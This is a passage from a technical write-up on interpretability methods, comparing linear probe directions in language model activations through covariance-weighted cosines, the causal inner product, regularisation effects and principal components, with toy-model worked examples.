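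Suppose two probes have identical weights, of total length 1, on 100 dimensions where the activations have a standard deviation of 1. On the other 8,092 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.01, their weights are unrelated and have a total length of 2. The ordinary cosine between the probes is only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9996, because the shared weights contribute a variance of 1 to each probe's scores and the unrelated weights contribute only 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004.

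### The correlation between two sets of scores

The covariance-weighted cosine puts the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, into the usual formula:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. To see what it measures in general, subtract the mean from the activations, so that they average to zero. The score of an activation x is u·x along one direction and v·x along the other, and the average product of the two scores is

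E[(u·x)(v·x)] = uᵀ E[xxᵀ] v = uᵀΣv

uᵀΣv is the covariance of the scores along u and v, and uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are their variances. The weighted cosine, uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv), is therefore the correlation between the two sets of scores. We can compute it by scoring the same texts along both directions and correlating the results, without building the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix Σ.

If the activations were not centred, the average product would mostly reflect the offset they share, and almost any two directions would get a value near 1 or −1.

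Weighting can also lower a cosine. In GPT-2 small, the cosine between the difference of means and the logistic probe is 0.991. It would fall to 0.59 if the activations varied ten times as widely along the small part of the probe perpendicular to the difference of means as along the difference of means itself, with no correlation between the two.

The measure also doesn't depend on the units of the activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object, although software stores both as lists of d numbers. As with standardised activations, rescaling an entry of the activations multiplies the steering vector's entry by the scaling factor and divides the probe's weight by it. The ordinary cosine between two probes, or between a probe and a steering vector, therefore changes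 with the units. The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes stays the same because the change in Σ cancels the change in the weights.

The weighted cosine depends on which texts are used to compute Σ. Two directions may give almost identical scores on template sentences but quite different scores on web pages, so a paper that reports this cosine should name the texts. Unrelated directions also reach higher values than with the ordinary cosine. When the data effectively occupy fewer than 100 dimensions, the weighted cosines of random directions have a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 or more, compared with 0.011 for ordinary cosines in 8,192 dimensions.

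### Predicting whether a probe transfers

The main evidence for the weighted cosine comes from probes trained on one dataset and tested on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did this with ten datasets about truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for different kinds of factual and ethical truth mostly transferred to one another, but they failed on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. For each pair of datasets, the paper computed the cosine between the two probes, weighted by the covariance of the test data. A linear fit on this cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

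Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to 24 datasets, three models and several layers. They split each target dataset in half, using one half to compute the covariance and train a reference probe, and the other to measure the AUROC of the probe trained on other data.

| Datasets | Model | Layers | R², weighted cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
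|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.3-70B | 20, 50 and 65 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Gender classification | Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| General language tasks | Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The weighted cosine had an R² above 0.93 in every condition. The ordinary cosine's R² at layer 33 was 0.44, lower than the 0.56 in the earlier paper, possibly because the later paper splits the target data.

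The general language tasks include sentiment, topic classification and yes/no questions. The ordinary cosine between probes for these tasks was nearly useless for predicting whether one would work on another's data, even when the cosine was low.

The weighting needs the covariances between activation entries as well as their variances. When Ying and colleagues kept only the variances, R² fell to 0.002 on the general tasks and to between 0.42 and 0.72 elsewhere. Standardising the activations and then taking the ordinary cosine is therefore not a substitute for the full weighting. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method for stabilising a covariance matrix estimated from few texts, made almost no difference.

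### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

The explanation needs only two quantities. Let δ be the difference between the class means on the target data and Σ_w the covariance within a class, averaged over the two classes. For any direction u, define

s = uᵀδ / √(uᵀΣ_w u)

This is the gap between the class means along u, counted in within-class standard deviations. The best linear probe, Σ_w⁻¹δ (derived in the next section), gives the largest possible gap, called the Fisher distance:

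z = √(δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ)

With classes of equal size, the total covariance consists of the spread within classes plus the gap between them:

Σ = Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ

Scale u so that uᵀΣ_w u = 1, which makes uᵀδ equal to s, and write v for the best probe. The three parts of the weighted cosine are then

- uᵀΣv = s(1 + z²/4)
- uᵀΣu = 1 + s²/4
- vᵀΣv = z²(1 + z²/4)

and together they give

cos_Σ(u, v) = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

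When z is large, this is close to s/√(4 + s²). If the scores in each class are also normally distributed, the AUROC of u is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Both are S-shaped functions of s, and plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. Weighted cosines of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.21, 0.50, 0.79 and 0.97.

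In the limiting formula, the weighted cosine is the correlation between the candidate's scores and the labels. If the reference probe separates the classes so well that the spread within each class is negligible, it gives one score to every positive text and another to every negative text, so its scores are equivalent to the labels. It is not so surprising that the weighted cosine tracks AUROC, since both measure how well the candidate separates the target classes.

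The weighted cosine also has limited practical use because computing it takes labelled target data, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method such as CCS could supply the reference probe instead, but they haven't tested this. For now, the result is more useful for showing that a low ordinary cosine between two probes is weak evidence that they detect different things.

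### Where the straight line breaks

Ying and colleagues tested four departures from their assumptions.

Replacing Σ with the within-class covariance Σ_w makes the cosine exactly s/z. The AUROC is still S-shaped but the cosine is not, so their curves no longer cancel. On the truthfulness data, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83.

**Difference of means as the reference.** The derivation works for any candidate u, but the reference has to be close to the best linear probe. When the reference was a difference of means, R² was 0.79 on the same data. Logistic probes were close enough in every condition.

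When the classes overlap enough that z is small, the slope of the line depends on z, so each dataset has its own line. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, a single line through all the points had an R² of only 0.67. Ying and colleagues report that z exceeded 20 in all their real datasets and reached 2,725, but these figures are probably far too high. They come from the half of the data used for fitting, which has fewer texts than dimensions, so some direction nearly always separates the classes with almost no spread. Their probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the datasets they were trained for, and an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of only 2.3 standard deviations. The claim that real datasets avoid this problem depends on these estimates of z, though the high R² values don't.

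**Unbalanced classes.** If a fraction π of the texts is positive, the ¼ in the formulas becomes π(1 − π). A direction with s = 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 at any class balance, but its weighted cosine with a near-perfect reference is 0.71 when the classes are balanced and 0.27 when 2% of the texts are positive. In simulations with positive shares from 50% down to 0.4%, R² fell to 0.84. A researcher looking for rare events, such as lies in ordinary conversation, can't interpret these cosines using the scale for balanced classes.

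### The toy model

In the toy model, the within-class covariance is diag(1, 16), and the differences of means are (1, 4) for concept A and (4, 1) for concept B. Dividing each entry by the variance of its coordinate gives the best linear probe, which is (1, 0.25) for A and (4, 0.0625) for B.

For concept A, the total covariance is

Σ = diag(1, 16) + ¼δδᵀ = [1.25, 1; 1, 20]

with a semicolon between the rows. Take u = (1, 4) and v = (4, 1), which has the same direction as (1, 0.25). Then Σv = (6, 24), so uᵀΣv = 102 and vᵀΣv = 48. The remaining term, uᵀΣu, is 329.25, and the cosine is 102/√(329.25 × 48) ≈ 0.81. The table gives the results for both concepts, with AUROCs that assume bell-shaped clouds.

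| Difference of means against the best probe | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Cosine weighted by within-class covariance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cosine weighted by total covariance | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, best probe | 0.84 | 0.998 |

The two methods' directions have an ordinary cosine of 0.47 for concept A and 0.97 for concept B. Their scores for A are much more alike than that cosine suggests. Their scores for B are slightly less alike, because B's difference of means leans a little towards the vertical axis, along which the texts vary most.

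The within-class version is 0.75 for both concepts, so each difference of means achieves 75% of the best possible gap, s/z. Weighting by the total covariance gives higher values because the scores of any two directions that separate the classes are correlated for that reason alone. The effect is larger for B, whose classes are further apart. The within-class version is better for finding out whether two good detectors also agree about texts within one class.

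### The causal inner product

An older proposal takes its weights from the model's vocabulary. A language model has an unembedding vector for every token. The inner product of this vector with the final activation is the token's logit, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of Aᵀ, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This can change the angles between the vectors, so the probabilities alone don't determine which angles are right.

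Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, settle the choice by a requirement about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change while the other stays fixed, like the language of a word and its grammatical gender. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all such pairs perpendicular. To get a formula, they assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, its scores on two separable concepts are independent. Their concrete example is

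⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This version is for directions between unembedding vectors. Activations transform the opposite way, so for directions between final activations the matrix is C itself. The resulting cosine has a simple interpretation: add u to the final activation and record how much each token's logit changes, do the same with v, and correlate the two lists of changes over the vocabulary.

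Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with word pairs for 27 concepts and found that most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such orthogonality is trivial in high-dimensional spaces, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Whitening (the rescaling that C⁻¹ performs) can also produce it by itself. The same doubt applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which compared 28 pairs of languages in three models and found their directions largely separable under the causal inner product. A fair control would whiten with a matrix unrelated to the vocabulary and check whether the directions look any less separable.

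In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran a control of this kind on another task, carrying a concept direction from one language to another. Whitening by the unembedding covariance beat plain alignment in 50.3% of comparisons across 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening by a fake covariance, with the same amounts of variance along random axes, beat plain alignment in 51.0%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.95), so the particular axes of C didn't help.

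However, this may not be a fair test of Park's proposal, because Acharya and colleagues describe their concept vectors as differences of activations but whiten them with the formula for unembedding vectors. The choice of formula matters a lot because their concept vectors lay mostly in directions where the unembedding vectors vary little. On average, half of a concept vector's squared length fell along axes that together hold only 7% of the unembedding vectors' variance. For random vectors, the corresponding figure was 24%. Weighting by C nearly removes this half from the cosine, while weighting by C⁻¹ makes it dominate.

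### Reading or changing outputs

The cosine weighted by the covariance of a set of texts' activations is the natural measure of whether two directions read the same thing from those texts. It can't show whether the directions have similar effects on the model's output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives an example of a direction that detected truth well but wasn't a good way to make the model more accurate. It extracted one truth direction that worked across all its datasets and others that each worked on only one, then added each direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations during 1,024 factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly raised the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one (by 0.05 on average, in log-probability), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small.

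For questions about outputs, the weights should reflect how strongly the later layers respond to each direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in each output per small change in each activation entry. The output-weighted cosine is

(Ju)·(Jv) / (‖Ju‖ ‖Jv‖)

Perpendicular vectors can have a cosine of 1 under this measure if the later layers respond to both in the same way. Suppose the toy model has two outputs, one that changes by 10 per unit of horizontal movement and one that changes by 1 per unit of vertical movement. For concept A, the difference of means becomes (10, 4) and the best probe becomes (10, 0.25), so their cosine is 0.94 instead of 0.47.

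At the last layer, if we ignore the final normalisation step, J is the matrix of unembedding vectors. The output-weighted cosine is then the same as the causal cosine for activations, apart from centring. At earlier layers J differs from text to text, so we have to average it, and it describes only the effects of small interventions. To find the effect of a large intervention, we have to make it and measure the output.

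The ordinary cosine still determines exactly how much of one direction remains when a researcher removes the component along another from the activations. A direction with a cosine of c to the removed one keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its squared length. At c = 0.47 that is 78%, so removing the difference of means for concept A would leave most of the best probe's direction in place.

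## Why difference of means and logistic probes diverge

Published cosines between a difference of means and a logistic probe range from about 0.2 to 0.99, even though both methods use the same labelled activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines averaged over layers. For compassion, they are 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, they are 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, the cosine averages 0.85. It exceeds 0.95 in the earliest layers and falls to just above 0.75 near layer 15.

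Mehrafarin and Konstas, who probed for activations that lead a model to the right answer, found the lowest cosines. Their probe weights had a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen with a vector that is almost the same as the difference of means. Noise in the weights lowers such cosines, but the two methods would usually find different directions even with unlimited data, because they estimate different vectors.

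### The probe divides by the variance

Suppose the activations of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance Σ_w. The log-odds that a text with activation x has the concept are then, up to a constant,

−½(x − μ₊)ᵀΣ_w⁻¹(x − μ₊) + ½(x − μ₋)ᵀΣ_w⁻¹(x − μ₋)

Both terms contain xᵀΣ_w⁻¹x, which cancels. With δ = μ₊ − μ₋, this leaves

δᵀΣ_w⁻¹x + constant

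A logistic probe models the log-odds as w·x + b. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ_w, training with unlimited data and no penalty gives w = Σ_w⁻¹δ, up to length, as Marks and Tegmark prove in an appendix. If the covariances differed, the log-odds would have quadratic terms and no linear probe could match them exactly. The approximation seems to hold in practice. Ying and colleagues found that the scores within each class were close to Gaussian, and that replacing a trained logistic probe with Σ_w⁻¹δ hardly changed their covariance-weighted cosines.

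The formula is easiest to read along the principal axes of Σ_w, where the variations are unrelated. If σᵢ² is the variance along axis i, the probe's entry there is δᵢ/σᵢ². The difference of means counts every axis by how far the concept moves the activations. The probe discounts the axes along which activations vary a lot for other reasons. The cosine between them is

cos(δ, w) = δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ / (‖δ‖ ‖Σ_w⁻¹δ‖)

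It equals 1 when all the variances are the same. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, state that the two directions coincide only in that case. This is slightly too strong, because they also coincide for any single concept whose δ lies along one principal axis.

### How low the cosine can go

The cosine has a lower limit that depends only on how unequal the variances are. Write aᵢ = 1/σᵢ², and let m and M be the smallest and largest of these numbers. Since every aᵢ lies between m and M, (aᵢ − m)(M − aᵢ) is never negative, which rearranges to aᵢ² + mM ≤ (m + M)aᵢ. Multiplying by δᵢ² and adding over the axes gives

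‖w‖² + mM‖δ‖² ≤ (m + M) δ·w

The left side is at least 2√(mM)‖w‖‖δ‖, because a sum of two squares is never smaller than twice the product of the two numbers. Dividing through by the lengths gives

cos(δ, w) ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

where κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest. The limit is 0.8 for κ = 4, 0.47 for κ = 16 and 0.20 for κ = 100.

In the toy model, κ = 16. For concept A, δ = (1, 4) and w = (1, 0.25), so δ·w = 2 and the lengths are 4.12 and 1.03. The cosine is therefore 0.47, which is exactly the limit. A concept reaches the limit only if it moves activations by the same number of standard deviations along the highest-variance and lowest-variance axes and not at all along any other. Concept A moves them by one standard deviation along each. As a result, 94% of the squared length of the difference of means is vertical, and 94% of the probe's is horizontal.

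For concept B, the cosine is as high as 0.97 because the concept lies mostly along the quiet axis already.

The cosine between the two directions is a poor guide to how much better the probe classifies. For A, the difference of means misranks about 1.4 times as many positive-negative pairs as the probe (AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.84). For B, the directions are only 13 degrees apart, but the difference of means misranks about seven times as many pairs as the probe (AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.998).

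In a real model, the bound rules out almost nothing. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) measured activations at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B for 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. The variance was 25,570 along the top principal component and 0.021 along one of the paper's probes. κ is therefore at least 1.2 million, and the lower limit on the cosine is less than 0.002. The actual cosine depends on which axes the concept occupies.

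*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* attributes its low cosine for honesty in Qwen to greater overlap between the classes. Under the Gaussian formula, overlap alone does not affect the cosine. Multiplying concept A's δ by ten would separate the classes almost completely but leave the cosine at 0.47. Overlap and a low cosine may still occur together, because a δ of a given length produces more overlap when it lies along high-variance axes, and a small δ also makes both directions noisier.

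### A second feature that is not perpendicular

Marks and Tegmark attribute the divergence to interference between features. Suppose that truth moves activations along a direction θ_t, and that a second feature, unrelated to truth in the dataset, moves them along θ_f. If θ_f is not perpendicular to θ_t, the second feature also changes the score along θ_t. Training a logistic probe reduces this interference by turning the probe away from θ_f. The difference of means still points along θ_t, because the second feature is equally common among true and false statements and so cancels out.

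Taking both directions at length 1, let the second feature add variance s² along θ_f to background noise of variance σ² in every direction. The probe is then proportional to

θ_t − k(θ_t·θ_f)θ_f, with k = s²/(σ² + s²)

Training therefore removes a share k of the truth direction's component along θ_f. The toy model fits this if the second feature is vertical and adds a variance of 15 to a background variance of 1. Then k = 15/16, and removing that share of the vertical component of (1, 4) leaves (1, 0.25), which is the probe for concept A.

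When the second feature has very high variance, k approaches 1 and the probe becomes perpendicular to θ_f. If the cosine between θ_t and θ_f is c, the cosine between the probe and θ_t is then √(1 − c²). A single feature with c = 0.1 lowers this cosine only to 0.995. But the c² terms add up over features that are perpendicular to one another, so a hundred of them with c = 0.08 each would lower it to 0.6. Since models probably represent far more features than they have dimensions, small overlaps like these should be common.

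The argument depends on the second feature having the same average in both classes. Fel and colleagues state this assumption as a requirement that the concept vary independently of everything else in the data used to extract the direction. They expect balanced contrast data to satisfy it. If the second feature is correlated with the labels, the difference of means also contains part of it, and which method it affects more depends on where the feature lies in activation space.

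The table shows this for the toy model. The second feature moves activations 2 units up, along the loud axis, in the first row and 1 unit to the right, along the quiet axis, in the second row. Each cell gives the change in score that the second feature causes, as a percentage of the change that the concept causes. The first figure in each cell applies if no training text had the second feature, and the second figure applies if all the positive texts had it and none of the negative ones did.

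| | Difference of means | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Concept B, second feature upwards | 12% → 32% | 1% → 2% |
| Concept A, second feature to the right | 6% → 11% | 50% → 67% |

A confound along a high-variance direction barely affects the logistic probe, but one along a low-variance direction affects it strongly. Neither method is therefore always better than the other at resisting spurious correlations.

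Even without such correlations, the probe's tilt away from the difference of means is appropriate only for texts with the same covariance as the training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore multiply the difference of means by Σ_w⁻¹ only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise use it unchanged.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum report, compared eight methods on 18 datasets with Llama-2-13b-chat. The Σ_w⁻¹δ probe beat difference of means within a dataset but transferred significantly worse than the other methods. Marks replied that he had seen the same pattern when comparing the probe with difference of means.

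The tilt may not be the only reason, though. Each probe had 400 training questions in 5,120 dimensions, far too few to estimate and invert a covariance matrix. Logistic regression, which would converge to the same direction with enough data, transferred about as well as the other methods.

### How the penalty moves the probe

The L2 penalty can move a probe all the way from Σ_w⁻¹δ to the difference of means. Emneby and colleagues derive this for ridge regression, which fits a linear prediction of a target with an L2 penalty. Along each principal axis of the activations, the weight is

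weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

When the target has two classes, the covariance in the numerator is proportional to the difference of means δ. When λ = 0, each entry of δ is divided by the corresponding variance. When λ/n is much larger than every variance, the denominators are nearly equal, so the weights are nearly proportional to δ. The next table covers concept A between these two extremes. Its first column is the amount added to both within-class variances.

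| Added to each variance | Probe direction | Cosine with difference of means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.25) | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 1 | (1, 0.47) | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 16 | (1, 2.13) | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Very large | (1, 4) | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A researcher can therefore report almost any cosine between 0.47 and 1 for this concept by choosing the penalty.

Emneby and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover logistic probes, but under a heavy penalty these probes also approach the difference of means direction. A heavy penalty keeps w small, so t = yᵢw·xᵢ is small and the loss log(1 + exp(−t)) is close to log 2 − t/2. The best w is then proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ, which for classes of equal size is proportional to μ₊ − μ₋. An unpenalised intercept gives the same result for unequal classes.

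*Beyond Fixed Directions* argues that its average cosine of 0.85 is important because the difference of means direction comes from a simple formula, while the logistic probe's direction comes from optimisation and could have been different. This reasoning holds only if the regularisation penalty was light enough to let the probe find a different direction.

With a very light penalty, the probe approaches the unpenalised optimum if no linear boundary separates the training texts perfectly. When one does, as is usual with fewer texts than dimensions, Marks and Tegmark cite a result that the probe turns towards the widest-margin separator, the boundary with the largest gap to the nearest texts. This boundary depends on the texts closest to it rather than on the full covariance, so Σ_w⁻¹δ is no longer the right prediction for the probe's direction.

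If the noise is spread evenly over far more dimensions than there are texts, all the texts are about equally close to the boundary, and the widest-margin direction is near the difference of means. A high cosine can therefore come from a small sample as well as from a heavy penalty.

Without a penalty, a regression probe also magnifies chance covariances along directions in which the activations vary little. For an axis unrelated to the target, the sample covariance over n examples is typically about σ_vσ_f/√n in size, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations along that axis and of the target. Dividing by σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero. Emneby and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero on 3,976 of 4,096 principal axes, so an unpenalised probe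 had many axes on which to fit noise. Its error was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on held-out ones, while a ridge probe with a well-chosen penalty had errors of 0.27 and 0.28.

The unpenalised probe was 85 degrees from the direction found by distributed alignment search, which is trained on the model's outputs, while the ridge probe was 26 degrees from it. But Emneby and colleagues used interventions to choose the ridge penalty, and heavier penalties increased the angle again.

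If the activations are standardised first, a probe with a very heavy penalty approaches the standardised difference of means, with entries δⱼ/sⱼ, where sⱼ is the standard deviation of activation entry j. Converting the probe's weights to the original coordinates divides by sⱼ again, giving δⱼ/sⱼ². For concept A, this is the direction (1, 0.25), whose cosine with the difference of means is 0.47, compared with 1.00 without standardising. The converted vector ignores the covariances between entries, so in a real model it generally differs from Σ_w⁻¹δ too.

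Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show the effect of scale in *Navigating Neural Space*, using image classifiers and an example with two-entry vectors. In the example, the concept lies entirely along the first entry. Multiplying that entry by 1,000 shrinks its logistic weight by about the same factor, so the probe's direction turns towards the second entry, which contains only noise. The difference of means still points along the first entry.

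Pahde and colleagues also planted concepts such as timestamps in medical images, which let them measure the change each one caused in the activations. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to this change than a linear classifier's weights, but the classifier separated the images better. Rescaling the activations brought the classifier's weights closer to the change, but the difference of means was still closer.

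### Turning a readout into a pattern

Researchers who decode brain recordings met this problem earlier. Haufe and colleagues published the standard remedy in 2014, and Fel and colleagues apply it to language models. They call the probe a filter, because it extracts the concept from the activations, and the difference of means a pattern, because it describes how activations change with the concept. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the activations gives a pattern:

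a = Σw

Entry j of a is the covariance between activation entry j and the probe's score, so again we don't need to build the matrix.

A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a simple example. Suppose one measurement is the target minus some noise and another is the noise alone. Their sum equals the target, so both get a weight of 1, although the second contains no information about the target. The second measurement's covariance with the prediction is zero, so the pattern is (1, 0).

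For the best linear probe, the conversion returns the difference of means exactly. With two classes of equal size, Σ = Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ, so

Σ(Σ_w⁻¹δ) = δ + ¼δ(δᵀΣ_w⁻¹δ)

which is a multiple of δ. In the toy model, the probe for concept A has the direction (4, 1), and the total covariance turns it into (6, 24), or 6 × (1, 4).

Mehrafarin and Konstas applied the conversion to 150 probes, covering 25 tasks at three layers of two models. The patterns had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of means, compared with 0.30 and 0.23 for the raw weights. Most of this agreement follows from the algebra. A least-squares probe fitted without a penalty satisfies Σw = Cov(x, y), where y is the label. Cov(x, y) is proportional to δ, so the pattern Σw is too, even if the labels are random. For a logistic probe, Cov(x, y) equals the covariance of x with the predicted probabilities instead of the scores,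 so the pattern is only approximately proportional to δ.

Mehrafarin and Konstas computed all the vectors on each probe's own training data. The 0.99 therefore shows that the low raw cosines come from the covariance, but it isn't independent evidence that the probe found the same concept. Computing the covariance on new texts makes the test stricter, because weights fitted to chance patterns in the training sample no longer convert back to δ.

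The conversion also requires a lightly penalised probe. A heavily penalised probe for concept B already points along the difference of means, (4, 1). Multiplying it by the total covariance gives (21, 20.25), which lowers its cosine with the difference of means from 1 to 0.87.

The distinction matters for removing a concept. Removing the component along the difference of means from every activation makes the class means equal, so no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. In the toy model, this lowers the AUROC for concept A to 0.5. Removing the component along the best probe instead leaves an AUROC of 0.75, because the class means still differ along the remaining axis.

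### What to check when the cosine is low

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious.

1. Confirm that both directions come from the same texts, layer and token position, that both point towards the concept, and that the probe's weights are in the original coordinates.
2. Refit the probe on unstandardised activations with a very heavy penalty. The cosine should rise to nearly 1. If it doesn't, the two methods are using different data or the code has an error.
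3. Measure the split-half agreement of each method and work out the cosine that noise alone would allow. *Concept Direction Reliability* found probe weights much less reproducible than differences of means, so this limit may already be low.
4. Multiply the lightly penalised probe by the covariance of texts that it was not trained on. If the result matches the difference of means, the low cosine comes from the shape of the activations.
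5. If a gap remains, score the same texts along both directions and read the texts within one class on which the scores differ most. A shared property, such as length or topic, is a candidate for the second feature, and balancing it across the classes before extracting both directions again will test it.

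## When the first principal component is the concept

The difference of means and the logistic probe both use labels, so whatever they find has to differ between the two classes in the training texts. PCA doesn't use labels, so its first component matches the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation in the data.

### When the first component points along δ

For two classes of equal size, the covariance of the pooled activations is again Σ = Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ. Multiplying it by the difference of means δ gives

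Σδ = Σ_wδ + ¼‖δ‖²δ

The difference of means δ is exactly a principal component only when it lies along a principal axis of the within-class spread, meaning that the within-class covariance Σ_w maps δ to a multiple of itself. In that case, δ is the first component if ¼‖δ‖² plus the within-class variance along δ exceeds the variance along every perpendicular direction.

Otherwise the first component v points somewhere else. If λ is the variance along it, then Σv = λv, and unless v is perpendicular to δ this rearranges to

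v ∝ (λI − Σ_w)⁻¹δ

Along a principal axis with within-class variance σᵢ², the first principal component v has an entry proportional to δᵢ/(λ − σᵢ²), where δ is the difference of means and λ is the total variance along v. PCA therefore exaggerates the concept's shift along high-variance axes. The best probe has entries δᵢ/σᵢ², so it shrinks the shift along those axes. Because PCA and the probe deviate from δ in opposite ways, the cosine between them can be lower than the cosine of either with δ.

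The toy model shows this for both concepts.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 4) | (4, 1) |
| First component | (0.05, 1) | (0.09, 1) |
| Share of total variance | 94% | 77% |
| Cosine with difference of means | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Cosine with best probe | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| AUROC of first component | 0.76 | 0.59 |

PCA almost entirely misses concept B, although the best probe separates its classes with an AUROC of 0.998. The first principal component is the direction of largest variance in the data, and good separation doesn't ensure that the concept's shift produces enough variance to determine that direction. If the shift were twice as large, the cosine would rise from 0.33 to 0.86, and if it were three times as large, to 0.99.

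For concept A, the first component has a cosine of 0.98 with the difference of means, but this doesn't show that PCA found the concept. Subtracting each activation's class mean removes the concept's shift completely, and the first component, now exactly vertical, still has a cosine of 0.97 with A's difference of means. PCA returned the direction of greatest background variation, which happens to lie 14 degrees from concept A's direction. In the version of concept B with the tripled shift, subtracting the class means turns the first component by 68 degrees, so there the concept did determine it.

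The concept also adds less variance when the classes are unbalanced. With 10% positive texts, the ¼ in the formula falls to 0.09, so the concept adds about a third as much variance as in a balanced set. A researcher who uses PCA because there are no labels usually doesn't know the share of positive texts.

### First components that were something else

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, in which the vector from a country to its capital should be the same for both pairs. The first principal component of the words' activations at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b mainly tracked word length rather than the relation between country and capital. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which distorted the parallelogram.

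Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions where the variation between groups is large relative to the variation within them. The parallelograms improved greatly. The method needs labels showing which word pairs share a relation. Because it is designed to tighten those groups, new word pairs would be a fairer test of the improvement.

Marks and Tegmark found that when they took activations over a statement's last word instead of its full stop, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. They also found that LLaMA-2-7B's activations for statements comparing two numbers clustered by features such as whether the statement contained the token "eighty".

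*The Geometry of Truth* calls a feature salient if the data vary strongly along its direction, and uses salience to explain a less obvious way the first principal component can fail to match the concept. Suppose a dataset combines statements like "The city of Beijing is in China" with their negations. One feature might represent truth and another a close association between the city and the country. Association goes with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. If association is the more salient feature, the first component separates true from false statements in both halves, but in opposite directions. Taking the difference of means over the combined data cancels the association. Plots for LLaMA-2-13B show a similar reversal between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while in LLaMA-2-70B both sets separate in the same direction.

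Von Rütte and colleagues suggest that PCA lost accuracy with more tokens because it finds the concept only when the concept is the direction of maximum variance, which becomes less likely as tokens with different representations are added to the data.

One remedy is to subtract the background variation. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) reports that ordinary PCA did not separate squatting from cycling in unstandardised sensor readings. The method it proposes finds directions along which the data of interest vary more than a reference set without the signal. In the toy model, subtracting the within-class covariance from the pooled covariance leaves ¼δδᵀ, whose top eigenvector is δ. Subtracting only 80% of the within-class covariance still raises the cosine for concept B from 0.33 to 0.94. It is hard to find a reference set that varies as the main data do in every respect except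 the concept.

### Pair differences and the effect of subtracting the mean

Contrast pairs offer another way to suppress the background. Write the difference for pair i as Δᵢ = m + eᵢ, where m is the mean difference and the eᵢ average to zero. The cross terms vanish when we average over pairs, which leaves

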